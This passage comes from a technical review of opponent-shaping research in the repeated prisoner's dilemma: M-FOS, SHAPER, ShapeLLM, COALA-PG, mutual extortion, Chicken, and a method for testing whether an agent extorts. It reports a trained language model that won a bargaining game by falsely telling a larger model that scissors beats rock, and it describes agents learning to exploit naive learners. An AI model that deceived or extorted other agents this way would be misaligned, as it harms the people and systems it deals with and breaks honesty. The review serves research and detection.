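When M-FOS defects outright, the learner has no reason to cooperate, but each update moves it only part of the way towards defection. When M-FOS returns to the extortion-like policy, cooperation again raises the learner's payoff, so it moves back towards cooperating. The learner keeps oscillating without settling on the best reply to either policy.

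Fixed extortion works even on a co-player who finds the best reply immediately, because the best reply is to cooperate. This cycle works only on a co-player who adapts slowly enough to keep cooperating for a while after cooperation has stopped benefiting them, but it can push their score below P.

Opponent shaping is broader than extortion and need not involve exploitation. LOLA also shapes its co-player, but two LOLA agents mostly learn to reciprocate. M-FOS also learns to cooperate when it trains against copies of itself.

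### Extortion against a co-player that keeps up

Lu and colleagues tested whether M-FOS relied on the learner being slow by pairing it with a co-player that learns much faster. This co-player is given M-FOS's next policy before the episode begins and takes a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply, so M-FOS can no longer exploit its cooperation by suddenly switching to outright defection.

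M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than the payoff from mutual cooperation. When Lu and colleagues plotted the two players' payoffs against each other, the points lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS. They identify this as zero-determinant extortion and believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover it.

The score also fits this interpretation. Under these payoffs, an extortioner facing a full cooperator earns

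Extortioner's score = −1 + (χ − 1)/(2χ + 1)

which approaches −0.5 as the extortion factor χ grows. A score of −0.71 corresponds to a χ of about 3, if the co-player cooperated fully. A perfect best responder would concede to a higher factor as well, so M-FOS may have left some points unclaimed. One possible reason is that this co-player climbs a gradient, and the reward for conceding shrinks as χ rises.

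*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, reports that M-FOS's discovery of extortion surprised the researchers. M-FOS had no prior knowledge of the strategy, which Press and Dyson had published only ten years earlier. Dharna and colleagues suggest that a machine could easily have found it first if history had gone slightly differently. They also report that LOLA surprised its designers by rediscovering tit-for-tat.

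### The training algorithm affects what M-FOS learns

Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better result for each co-player. One was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a single network in small gradient-based steps. The other was a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best performer. Their appendix gives the results separately:

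| Co-player | Training algorithm | M-FOS's score | Co-player's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Naive learner | Genetic algorithm | −0.75 | −1.69 |
| LOLA | PPO | −1.03 | −1.02 |
| LOLA | Genetic algorithm | −0.73 | −2.09 |

Only the version trained by genetic algorithm exploited LOLA. The PPO version did no better than LOLA, and both players scored close to the payoff for mutual cooperation. Against a naive learner, both versions earned more than that payoff, but only the PPO version pushed the learner's payoff below P.

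In 2018, Foerster and colleagues tried to exploit LOLA with a second-order version, which assumes that its co-player uses ordinary LOLA. It scored −1.17 against LOLA, worse than the −1.04 that two LOLA agents averaged against each other. They concluded that looking a further level ahead brought no gain, but warned that an adversary might succeed by using global search instead of gradients. A genetic algorithm is one such search method. Khan and colleagues found that only evolutionary training worked in their longer and more complex games.

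If an agent doesn't learn extortion in one training run, that is weak evidence that its reward doesn't favour extortion, because the training algorithm may not have found the strategy.

### SHAPER remembers the co-player's learning

In larger games, M-FOS uses one network to play and another to track the co-player's progress and direct the first. SHAPER, a method from Khan and colleagues, replaces the pair with a single recurrent network, which carries memory from move to move.

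SHAPER keeps its memory from one episode to the next and clears it only at the end of a trial, which is a series of episodes with one learning co-player. An agent needs memory of the current episode, called "history", to reward or punish recent moves. Memory of earlier episodes, called "context", shows how the co-player has been changing. Training adjusts the network only after each trial.

Khan and colleagues tested trained agents against new naive learners in a prisoner's dilemma of finite length. The SHAPER agent scored −0.1 per round while the learners it faced scored −2.8. The M-FOS agent scored −0.6, and its learners scored −2.3. SHAPER's scores imply that it cooperated in about a tenth of rounds, while the learners cooperated in nearly all of them.

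They also tested an earlier method called the Good Shepherd, which aims to maximise its score over a whole trial but remembers at most the last round. It has to play the same rule throughout a trial, as a fixed extortioner does. It scored −1.0 to −1.3 and finished ahead of its co-players, but they still scored well above the mutual-defection payoff of −2.

In another experiment, Khan and colleagues froze the naive learner after two episodes, so SHAPER could no longer change its policy. SHAPER switched to the best reply, exploiting learners that had frozen while cooperative and defecting against those that had frozen while defecting. It averaged −0.8 to the learners' −2.0. A version whose memory they erased between episodes did not adapt, and scored −1.25 to −1.75.

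A long horizon does not always lead to exploitation. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, players gather "cooperate" and "defect" coins and then interact, and each player's mix of coins determines how likely it is to cooperate. SHAPER scored 22.44 in this game and its naive co-player scored 21.49, whereas two naive learners trained together scored 5.56 each, so both players gained from the shaping by similar amounts.

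### ShapeLLM applies shaping to language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted these methods to large language models. Both players were copies of the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small language model. In each round, the model read a prompt with the payoffs and the players' last moves, then answered with a single token, "C" or "D", so it could not reason in writing or negotiate.

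The payoffs were R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Each trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated its parameters after every episode to raise its single-episode score. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total over all 100 rounds. Its prompt also included a running count of each of the four outcomes across the trial's episodes, which gave it indirect evidence of how the learner was changing. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained both players with PPO and named the method ShapeLLM.

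Two naive learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. When a shaper replaced one of them, it averaged 3.96 points and the remaining naive learner averaged 0.10. The shaper must have cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the learner in nearly all of them. The shaper's average is also higher than any fixed extortioner can earn under these payoffs, which is less than 3.67 even against a player who always cooperates.

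The shaper reached this result in three phases. It started by cooperating often and then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing.

Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the set-up in several ways:

| Set-up | Shaper's score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Learner initially cooperates about 75% of the time | 3.99 | 0.01 |
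| Learner initially cooperates about 50% of the time | 3.95 | 0.04 |
| Learner initially cooperates about 25% of the time | 3.98 | 0.07 |
| Prompt shows the payoffs as a table | 3.50 | 0.53 |
| Prompt lists the two actions in reverse order | 3.99 | 0.02 |
| Shaper receives 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The learner's starting policy made little difference to the final scores, although shapers had to keep cooperating for longer with learners that initially defected more. The shaper's own payoffs made a large difference. In the last row, where mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff, the same training led both players to cooperate almost all the time.

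In a separate ablation, Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper won just because it had more information. They trained two naive learners and gave one of them a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode. Both still ended in mutual defection, at 1 point each, so extra information within an episode doesn't explain the shaper's win. But this count restarted with each episode, while the shaper's carried over from one episode to the next. The ablation therefore doesn't separate the effect of a longer memory from that of a longer reward horizon.

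The naive learner kept cooperating for 0.10 points a round even though constant defection would have earned it at least 1. It may have done so because a learner that almost never defects rarely finds out that defecting would earn more points. The experiment with the reversed prompt gives this explanation some support. Both models began by cooperating in about 99% of rounds, and in some runs their policies stayed the same until the researchers added a reward for trying both actions. If the explanation is right, a learner that experimented more would probably be harder to exploit.

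The next table compares the main results from play against naive learners. The extortion limit is the score that a fixed extortioner approaches against a full cooperator as χ grows. The cooperation rates are approximations derived from the scores.

| Agent | P and R | Extortion limit | Agent's score | Learner's score | Agent cooperates | Learner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −2, −1 | −0.50 | −1.28 | −1.54 | 55% | 63% |
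| M-FOS | −2, −1 | −0.50 | −0.51 | −2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| SHAPER | −2, −1 | −0.50 | −0.1 | −2.8 | 10% | nearly 100% |
| ShapeLLM | 1, 3 | 3.67 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 3% | nearly 100% |

These figures measure slightly different things. M-FOS's average covers all 100 updates, including the early ones, when it was still getting the learner to cooperate. The ShapeLLM scores come from games played after training had ended, between a shaper and the learner it had trained with. They show how far exploitation had gone by then, but not whether the shaper could exploit a learner it had never encountered. SHAPER did exploit such a learner in the finite prisoner's dilemma.

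### Larger language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including one with seven billion parameters. They first trained the models as naive learners, with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels so that the models could not simply recall the game. All the models started out more cooperative than mutual defectors and then drifted into defection.

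They also trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split, against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort. In each round, both players receive a private rock-paper-scissors hand, exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins. The coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the winning hand, so honest players can do well by giving them to whoever values them more.

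After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, GPT-OSS-120B. In some conversations it claimed that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Unlike M-FOS and ShapeLLM, the smaller model could not shape its partner's learning across episodes, because GPT-OSS-120B's parameters never changed. It only had to find a good reply to a fixed and overly trusting partner.

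To get cooperation, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a simpler relative of LOLA that needs no second derivatives. It works with "advantages", which measure how much better an action turned out for a player than that player's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A1. Advantage Alignment adds the co-player's advantage, A2, weighted by how well the agent has done lately:

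Reinforcement = A1 + βγ × A2 × (discounted sum of the agent's earlier advantages)

Here γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The term pushes the agent towards reciprocity by reinforcing actions that help the co-player if recent rounds have gone well for the agent, and actions that hurt the co-player if those rounds have gone badly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained in this way against current and earlier versions of themselves averaged 2.96 points a round, close to full cooperation. With β set to zero, every run ended in defection, at 1 point a round. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators in the two bargaining games. In Trust-and-Split, for example, they won by 44.9 to 37.1.

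A language model can also adapt to a co-player during an interaction, without retraining, by using what is in its context window. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) finds that this kind of adaptation, too, leaves agents open to extortion.

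## What happens when two extorting learners meet

Two extortioners with fixed rules end in mutual defection, because each claims the larger share and neither cooperates first. Yet agents that have learned to extort can end up cooperating fully if they keep training against each other. An extortionate rule rewards the other player for cooperating more. Learners act on this reward, unlike fixed extortioners, so two learning extortioners can draw each other into cooperation.

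### Why each extortioner softens the other

Most of the experiments below use the payoffs R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. These are the payoffs from the LOLA and M-FOS experiments with 2 added to each, so cooperating still lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2. With these payoffs, an extortioner with χ = 2 and the largest possible φ plays (4/5, 0, 4/5, 0), which means it cooperates with probability 4/5 after its co-player has cooperated and never after its co-player has defected.

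Suppose two such players are stuck in mutual defection and one of them cooperates once. It loses 1 point by doing so. The other player cooperates in the next round with probability 4/5, and if it does, the first player gains 2 points. The first player's expected net gain after these two rounds is therefore 0.6 points. The first player may then cooperate in response, and the exchange continues until one of them fails to reciprocate. On average, the player who started the exchange gains 1.67 points in total and the other gains 3.33.

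Each player therefore raises its own payoff by giving way, even though its co-player gains twice as much. As the previous section showed, a naive learner will give way if its co-player's responsiveness is above one half. An extortioner with the largest possible φ has a responsiveness of (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1), which is above one half for every χ. Two naive learners that start from extortionate policies therefore have a way out of defection, which they would rarely have if they started from random policies.

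The way out may not lead to stable cooperation. If both players learn to cooperate whenever the other has just cooperated, the lapses that produced the unequal split disappear and both become more responsive. If they mainly learn to forgive defections, they become less responsive, and once responsiveness falls below one half, both gain by defecting again.

### The three-step argument

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) used this effect to explain when learning agents cooperate. They call an agent "learning-aware" if it trains to maximise its reward over many of a co-player's updates, as M-FOS does. In their mathematical model, each agent's policy consists of the four memory-one probabilities and a probability of cooperating in the first round, so they can calculate scores and gradients exactly, without sampling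 games.

Meulemans and colleagues first trained learning-aware agents against naive learners. The agents learned to extort, even when they started from constant defection. The researchers then searched for the values of χ and φ that best matched each of 64 trained policies. Zero-determinant extortion fitted the trained policies well and random policies badly. The researchers did not expect an exact match, since their agents discount future payoffs slightly and earn reward throughout the learner's training, including before it concedes.

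When two of these extortioners were then trained against each other, they became cooperative. In this model, a learning-aware agent plays the same rule in every episode, so when two of them meet, neither changes during the encounter and neither can shape the other's learning. Each agent's update is then the ordinary gradient of its score against the other's current rule. The two agents differ from a pair of naive learners only in that they start from extortion instead of a random policy.

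Finally, Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents against both naive learners and one another. Playing naive learners moved the agents from defection towards extortion, while playing one another moved them from extortion towards cooperation. Across 32 random starts, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another. In a group without naive learners, they stayed in mutual defection. The researchers explain that agents in such a group never see a co-player learn, so they cannot discover during training that a responsive policy could make others more cooperative.

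Mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group. A constant defector can raise its score by sometimes cooperating after defecting against a cooperator, because this teaches naive learners that cooperation is rewarded. Agents that started close to constant defection quickly learned to shape the naive learners and only later began to cooperate with each other. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either. Agents that started with it moved to a somewhat different rule that shaped naive learners faster, but they still cooperated fully with each other.

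LOLA is a useful test of this argument because the number of learning steps it simulates for its co-player can vary. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated few steps. The simulated learner then stays close to the real co-player, so LOLA responds both to the co-player's current behavior and to how it might learn. When the agents simulated many steps, the simulated learner drifted away from the real co-player, and both agents ended with low rewards.

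Those low rewards could have come from plain defection, so Meulemans and colleagues froze a LOLA policy trained with 20 steps and paired it with a new naive learner. The policy extorted the learner, which means the two LOLA agents had been trying to extort each other without success. Performance improved when the researchers added the ordinary gradient against the real co-player. Two learning extortioners can therefore stay deadlocked if each responds only to an imagined version of the other.

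### M-FOS moves from naive learners to self-play

Lu and colleagues had already used a training schedule that follows the first two steps in order. Every M-FOS agent first trained against naive learners, and the probability of meeting another M-FOS agent then rose gradually until the agents trained only against each other. Lu and colleagues introduced the schedule because independent learners in such games are unstable and depend heavily on their starting policies. Two M-FOS agents trained this way averaged a score of −1.01, compared with −1 for mutual cooperation, and their final policies were mostly close to tit-for-tat.

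*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment using the schedule in the original code. The chance of meeting a naive learner reached zero at update 667 of 1,024, so the last third of training was pure self-play. With the standard payoffs, the agents averaged 2.988 out of a possible 3. Agents may therefore need naive learners to reach cooperation but not to maintain it, at least for a few hundred updates.

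The same paper includes M-FOS agents trained only against naive learners. Against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, they had the second-lowest score of nine methods. They also did badly against SHAPER, which had also trained only against naive learners. M-FOS averaged 1.42 a round and SHAPER 1.35, close to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Against naive learners, they averaged 3.88 and 3.53. Their networks were fixed after training, and changing their play between episodes was not enough to end the deadlock.

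### COALA-PG in a mixed group

Meulemans and colleagues then developed COALA-PG ("co-agent learning-aware policy gradients") to test their argument on recurrent neural networks that learn from sampled games. Naive learners usually update on a batch of games played in parallel, 16 in this case. An action in one game has only a sixteenth of the influence on the learner's update, but the updated learner then plays all 16 games of the next episode. COALA-PG credits each action with its effect on all of those later games. By comparison, the M-FOS training rule gives the current episode 16 times too much weight, so the benefit of shaping has little influence on training.

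Each encounter consisted of 20 episodes of 10 rounds. A naive learner remembered only the current episode and updated after each one, while a learning-aware agent remembered the whole encounter. In the mixed group, four learning-aware agents trained together, and each met a naive learner 75% of the time. They had to infer which kind of co-player they had from its play alone.

When COALA-PG agents trained in a mixed group with naive learners and each other, they learned to extort the naive learners and cooperate among themselves. When they trained only against naive learners, they kept the learner's defection rate low early in the encounter and exploited its cooperation towards the end. Without naive learners in the group, they failed to cooperate. The mixed group also ended in defection when the M-FOS rule replaced COALA-PG, although the networks and the mix of co-players stayed the same.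 Training with both kinds of co-player is therefore not enough for cooperation if the training rule misses most of the benefit of shaping.

In another experiment, a COALA-PG agent and an M-FOS agent trained together, with naive learners still among their co-players. The two agents' average rewards were 0.850 and 0.853, where full cooperation would give 1. So an agent that would have ended up defecting against another of the same type can learn to cooperate if its co-player shapes its learning.

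Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the main COALA-PG results without the original code, which Meulemans and colleagues had not released. Their version passed the test of shaping naive learners, with returns of 1.376 and 1.401 against a pass mark of 0.40. It failed the mixed-group test, with a "recovery" of 0.035 against a pass mark of 0.5. A further attempt with the original number of optimisation steps also failed.

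It isn't entirely clear what "recovery" measures here. Lee and colleagues explain the term only for their test of SHAPER, where it means how much of a reward shortfall the retrained agent made up. If it means the same for COALA-PG, the reconstructed agents achieved 3.5% of the expected improvement, presumably over mutual defection. In that case, the test measured reward, so it doesn't show how often the agents cooperated with each other or whether they still extorted naive learners.

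The failure may come from an error in the reconstruction, since mixed-group training has more parts to get right than shaping alone. The result could also depend on details that the paper doesn't describe. The failure doesn't affect the mathematical model, but the evidence from neural networks comes from five runs by one team.

Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, provides weaker evidence than the repeat of the M-FOS schedule. DUOS learns a rule for updating a policy, and its base training consisted of 40% self-play, 40% play against naive learners and 20% play against near-constant cooperators and defectors. By the end of an encounter with DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other almost all the time, but in self-play training each copy was rewarded with the average of both scores, which gave it a direct reason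 to cooperate. In the M-FOS repeat, each agent trained on its own reward alone.

### Agents that learn within a single game

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* trains agents without separate naive learners. Its agents are recurrent networks that read the history of the current game, so they can adapt to a co-player during a game without changing their weights. Training also changes their weights. Each agent is therefore a fast learner within a game and a slow learner across games, and slow changes in one agent's weights can exploit the other's fast adaptation.

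Each game lasted 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one player, whose five probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agents did not know which they were facing. The researchers trained them with either advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of reinforcement learning, or predictive policy improvement (PPI), a method they developed. PPI trains a network to predict how a game will continue, uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours moves that lead to higher predicted rewards. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten random seeds.

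To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against random memory-one players. It learned to identify each player's strategy during the game and switch to a best response.
2. They froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because the frozen agent still adapted within each game and could be led into cooperating on unequal terms.
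3. They took two of the resulting extortioners and trained them against each other. Within each game, each drew the other towards cooperation. The weight updates then reinforced this change, and the pair became more cooperative from game to game.

In the second stage, the PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9 points a round, more than its co-player but slightly less than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation. The A2C extortioner averaged about 1.25, but its play followed an irregular pattern, which the researchers interpret as a complex strategy tailored to its co-player. The PPI agent's play looked more like ordinary extortion.

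The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. The agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. A2C agents did reach cooperation in the full mixed pool, so continued play against random strategies may help keep cooperation stable.

The outcome depends on the training conditions, and two ablations each led to mutual defection instead. In one, the researchers removed the random memory-one players, so the agents trained only against each other. In the other, they kept the random players but told each agent whom it was facing, including the exact probabilities of any memory-one player.

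Without varied co-players, an agent has little reason to learn to adapt during a game. If it already knows its co-player's strategy, it doesn't need to infer that strategy from the co-player's moves. In both cases, the agent responds less to what its co-player does, so the co-player has less to gain from shaping it. Adaptability makes agents vulnerable to extortion, but it also allows two of them to lead each other into cooperation.

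This is a second route to the same result, though not an independent one, since three of the researchers had also worked on COALA-PG.

### Chicken, where both sides keep pressing

Mutual pressure can end much worse in other games. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. In Lu and colleagues' version, both get 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets −1 and the other gets +1. If neither does, they crash and each gets −100.

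In this game, LOLA scores 0.94 against a naive learner, which scores −0.97. From most random starting policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability after a single update, and the learner adapts by swerving. But two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other. The two players' payoffs sum to zero in every outcome except a crash, so they must have crashed in about 86% of rounds.

Either agent could have scored far higher by swerving. A similar incentive leads two extortioners towards cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken each LOLA agent expects the other to learn naively and give way, so it keeps going straight. Lu and colleagues suggest that LOLA goes straight whether or not its opponent swerves, whereas an extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma rewards concessions with some cooperation.

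Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, found a similar contrast in single-round games whose players can predict each other's moves. Mutual cooperation paid 30 in both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When two LOLA agents each assumed that the other learned at a moderate rate, they averaged 29.79 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 21.17 in Chicken. Two naive learners would have averaged 20 in Chicken, with one always swerving and the other always going straight.

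The prisoner's dilemma has a single cooperative outcome that suits both players, but in Chicken each player prefers the outcome in which the other gives way, and tries to steer the other towards it. An agent that assumed a higher learning rate than its co-player did could win by 33.00 to 9.80. When both agents used a simplified version of LOLA and assumed high rates, each defected because it predicted that this would force the other to cooperate, which Hutter calls "arrogant behavior". The exact version was less prone to this, and at intermediate rates its most likely outcome was mutual cooperation.

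Agents that shape each other can avoid crashing in Chicken. Two M-FOS agents averaged −0.01 in Lu and colleagues' version, so they almost never crashed. But in Lee and colleagues' 2026 tests, where each agent scored 0 for a crash and 3 if both swerved, M-FOS and SHAPER agents trained only against naive learners averaged 0.06 and 0.26 against each other. These agents had learned that co-players give way, and had never trained against one that didn't.

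### Conditions outside the experiments

Cooperation through mutual extortion requires both agents to keep learning from their encounters with each other. A language model that adapts to a conversation while its weights stay fixed is like the frozen agent in the second stage above. It can be extorted, but it cannot reach the third stage through weight updates. The paper on the in-context experiments suggests that large models might learn to cooperate through mutual extortion, since they already adapt in context and train on varied data. The experiments do not test this suggestion, because their networks had a single recurrent layer of 128 units and chose between only two moves.

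The agents also need to learn at similar speeds. Meulemans and colleagues expect that COALA-PG would extort LOLA much as it extorts naive learners. LOLA would update many times during an encounter, and COALA-PG would observe those updates, but COALA-PG would update too slowly for LOLA ever to observe the changes. Systems from different developers could easily learn at different speeds, and the faster learner would then probably concede without getting the slower one to concede too.

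The outcome also depends on the mix of co-players, which the researchers controlled in these experiments. COALA-PG agents met naive learners in 75% of encounters, and agents in the in-context experiments played random players in half of their games. Outside the laboratory, anyone running a naive learner has a reason to replace it once others start extorting it. If everyone did so, new learning-aware agents would no longer meet the co-players that lead them out of defection. Agents might also know whom they are playing, and in the ablation that information was enough to prevent cooperation.

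Meulemans and colleagues tested COALA-PG in one richer environment, a two-player grid game called CleanUp-lite. Players earn points by picking apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. Players can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for five steps. COALA-PG agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, yet the naive learners earned more with them than with agents trained by the other methods, because there were more apples and less zapping. When COALA-PG agents also trained with each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less. This suggests that the effect can also occur in a game where cooperation takes a series of coordinated actions, although CleanUp-lite still has only two players and 20 grid cells.

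## How to test whether an agent has learned to extort

The six steps below distinguish extortion from strategies that resemble it, such as constant defection and tit-for-tat with lapses, and from agents that keep changing their rule. The first four steps require only enough games with the agent. The last two also require freezing the agent's policy and training new learners against it. The examples use the standard payoffs.

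### Step 1: Estimate the four probabilities

A tester can estimate the agent's probability of cooperating after each of the four outcomes by dividing the number of times the agent cooperated in the round after that outcome by the number of times the outcome occurred.

The co-players should follow fixed rules, so that any change in play comes from the agent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested every model against the same 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, unconditional defection and random play.

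The co-players also need to produce all four outcomes. A full cooperator, for example, can't be used to estimate p2 or p4. A coin-flipper produces every outcome, but some of them slowly, and Extort-2 spends only about 18% of its rounds against one in CD. Extort-2's p2 and p3 sum to 5/6, and distinguishing that from 1 takes roughly 70 observations each of CD and DC, or about 400 rounds at that rate.

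An agent that adapts during a game may notice that a coin-flipper never reacts and defect. The test should therefore also include co-players that respond, such as tit-for-tat with occasional mistakes or randomly chosen memory-one strategies. If the experimenter creates mistakes by altering the agent's moves, the count should use the move the agent chose as its response and the altered moves as the outcome.

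It is best to keep a separate estimate for each co-player. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the agent isn't following a single memory-one rule, and a pooled estimate may describe a rule it never plays. The agent may still extort some co-players, as the trained strategies at the top of the 204-strategy ranking do.

### Step 2: Apply a quick screen

*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* turns the definition of extortion into conditions on the four probabilities. Three of them are easy to check:

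| Condition | Examples that it rules out |
|---|---|
| p4 is near 0 | Win-stay-lose-shift, ZD-GTFT-2, unconditional cooperation |
| p1 is below 1 | Tit-for-tat, ZD-GTFT-2, grim trigger (cooperates until the first defection, then always defects) |
| p2 + p3 is below 1 | Tit-for-tat that sometimes defects after mutual cooperation |

The last condition means that the agent's probabilities of cooperating after CD and after DC, when the players made different moves, average less than one half.

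A constant defector passes all three checks. A lower limit on p1 excludes it, because Press and Dyson's recipe always gives a p1 above 1/2 under the standard payoffs. The full definition is stricter still and requires

p1 = [2(p2 + p3) + 1] / 3

Extort-2 satisfies the equation because its p2 + p3 is 5/6, which requires a p1 of 8/9, and its p1 is 8/9. An agent that cooperates a quarter of the time after every outcome does not satisfy it, because it would need a p1 of 2/3 and its p1 is 1/4.

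An extortioner can fail the screen by chance. In the 20-round match with an alternating player described earlier, Extort-2's estimated probabilities are (2/2, 1/5, 3/8, 0/4). The estimate of p1 is 1, but it rests on only two observations, and Extort-2 cooperates both times in 79% of such pairs. An observer needs 26 observations of mutual cooperation to have a 95% chance of seeing Extort-2 defect afterward at least once.

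### Step 3: Fit the nearest extortionate strategy

Estimated probabilities almost never satisfy the equation exactly. The paper therefore looks for the values of φ and χ that bring Press and Dyson's recipe closest to the estimates. "Closest" means the smallest sum of squared differences across the four probabilities, which is called the fit error here. Under the standard payoffs, the calculation reduces to

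A = 2(p1 − 1) − (p2 − 1) + 4·p3

B = 2(p1 − 1) + 4(p2 − 1) − p3

χ = −(4A + 21B) / (21A + 4B)

φ = (21A + 4B) / 425

For the 20-round sample, p1 − 1 is 0, p2 − 1 is −0.8 and p3 is 0.375. This gives A = 2.3 and B = −3.575, so

χ = 65.875 / 34 ≈ 1.94

φ = 34 / 425 = 0.08

Putting these values back into the recipe gives the nearest extortionate strategy:

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
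| Estimated from play | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Nearest extortionate strategy | 0.850 | 0.300 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| Difference | 0.150 | −0.100 | −0.100 | 0.000 |

The fit error is 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.0425. The estimates don't satisfy the exact definition, but the fitted χ is close to Extort-2's true value of 2.

Some of that accuracy is luck. If Extort-2 had cooperated after four of the eight DC rounds instead of three, the fitted χ would have been 1.51, and if it had cooperated after two, 2.72. For their validation, the researchers ran 2,000-round matches, each repeated 60 times. With that much data, they measured χ at 1.998 for Extort-2 and 10.007 for an extortioner whose true value is 10, with fit errors of zero to four decimal places.

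### Why χ and the fit error belong together

The next table applies the fit to exact probabilities, so none of the error comes from sampling.

| Strategy | Probabilities | Fitted χ | Fit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0) | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ZD-GTFT-2 | (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4) | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| ZD-SET-2 | (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 2.40 | 0.07 |
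| Win-stay-lose-shift | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 16.00 | 1.24 |
| Grim trigger | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 16.00 | 0.24 |
| Always defect | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −2.89 | 0.06 |
| Tit-for-tat with lapses | (4/5, 0, 1, 0) | 1.27 | 0.02 |

Win-stay-lose-shift's large error shows that it does not resemble any extortionate strategy, although χ alone would classify it as an extreme extortioner. The value of p4 does not affect the fitted χ and only adds its own square to the error, so grim trigger has the same χ as win-stay-lose-shift but a smaller error.

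Always-defect shows the opposite problem. Its error is small, but its χ is negative, whereas an extortioner's χ must be above 1.

ZD-SET-2, described earlier, fixes the co-player's score at 2 instead of extorting the co-player. It is harder to distinguish from an extortioner because its χ of 2.40 is plausible and its error is low. Nearly all of that error comes from its p4 of 1/4, which the quick screen would have caught.

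ZD-GTFT-2 gets a χ of 0.89, although its own shortfall is always twice its co-player's, because the fit measures gains above 1, while ZD-GTFT-2 fixes the ratio of shortfalls below 3. The ratio of gains above 1 varies with the co-player. ZD-GTFT-2 and its co-player gain 2 and 2 when the co-player always cooperates, 1.12 and 1.56 when it flips a coin, and −0.22 and 0.89 when it always defects. The fitted χ is a compromise across these cases, and a value below 1 indicates that the co-player tends to get the larger share.

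The paper's validation table lists "theoretic" χ values of 16 for win-stay-lose-shift and 0.89 for ZD-GTFT-2, which come from applying the fit to each strategy's exact probabilities. The table therefore shows that the method can recover a fitted χ from play, but not that every strategy with a high χ extorts.

No single error threshold works for all sample sizes. The lapsing tit-for-tat player in the last row is not an extortioner, but its error of 0.02 is smaller than the 0.04 from the 20-round sample of Extort-2, which is one. One way to set a threshold is to simulate the fitted strategy against the same co-players for the same number of rounds and measure how much error arises by chance.

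### When some outcomes never occur

If an outcome never occurs in a match, the paper fills in the missing probability with the agent's overall cooperation rate. This can hide extortion. Against a full cooperator, Extort-2 cooperates in 75% of rounds, so p2 and p4 would both become 0.75. The fitted χ then falls to 1.22 and the error rises to 0.58.

The same method misrepresents tit-for-tat. When tit-for-tat meets another cooperative player, only CC occurs, and filling in the other probabilities makes it look like an unconditional cooperator, with a χ of 0.06 and an error of 1.24. In the 204-strategy tournament, its median χ was also 0.06 and its mean error was 0.77. Because tit-for-tat never changes its rule, its figures mostly reflect missing data, although the paper takes such figures as a sign that high-scoring strategies adapt to their co-players.

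It is safer to leave the missing values blank and add co-players that produce the missing outcomes. The paper also suggests measuring strategies in a noisy enough environment.

### Step 4: Plot the two players' scores

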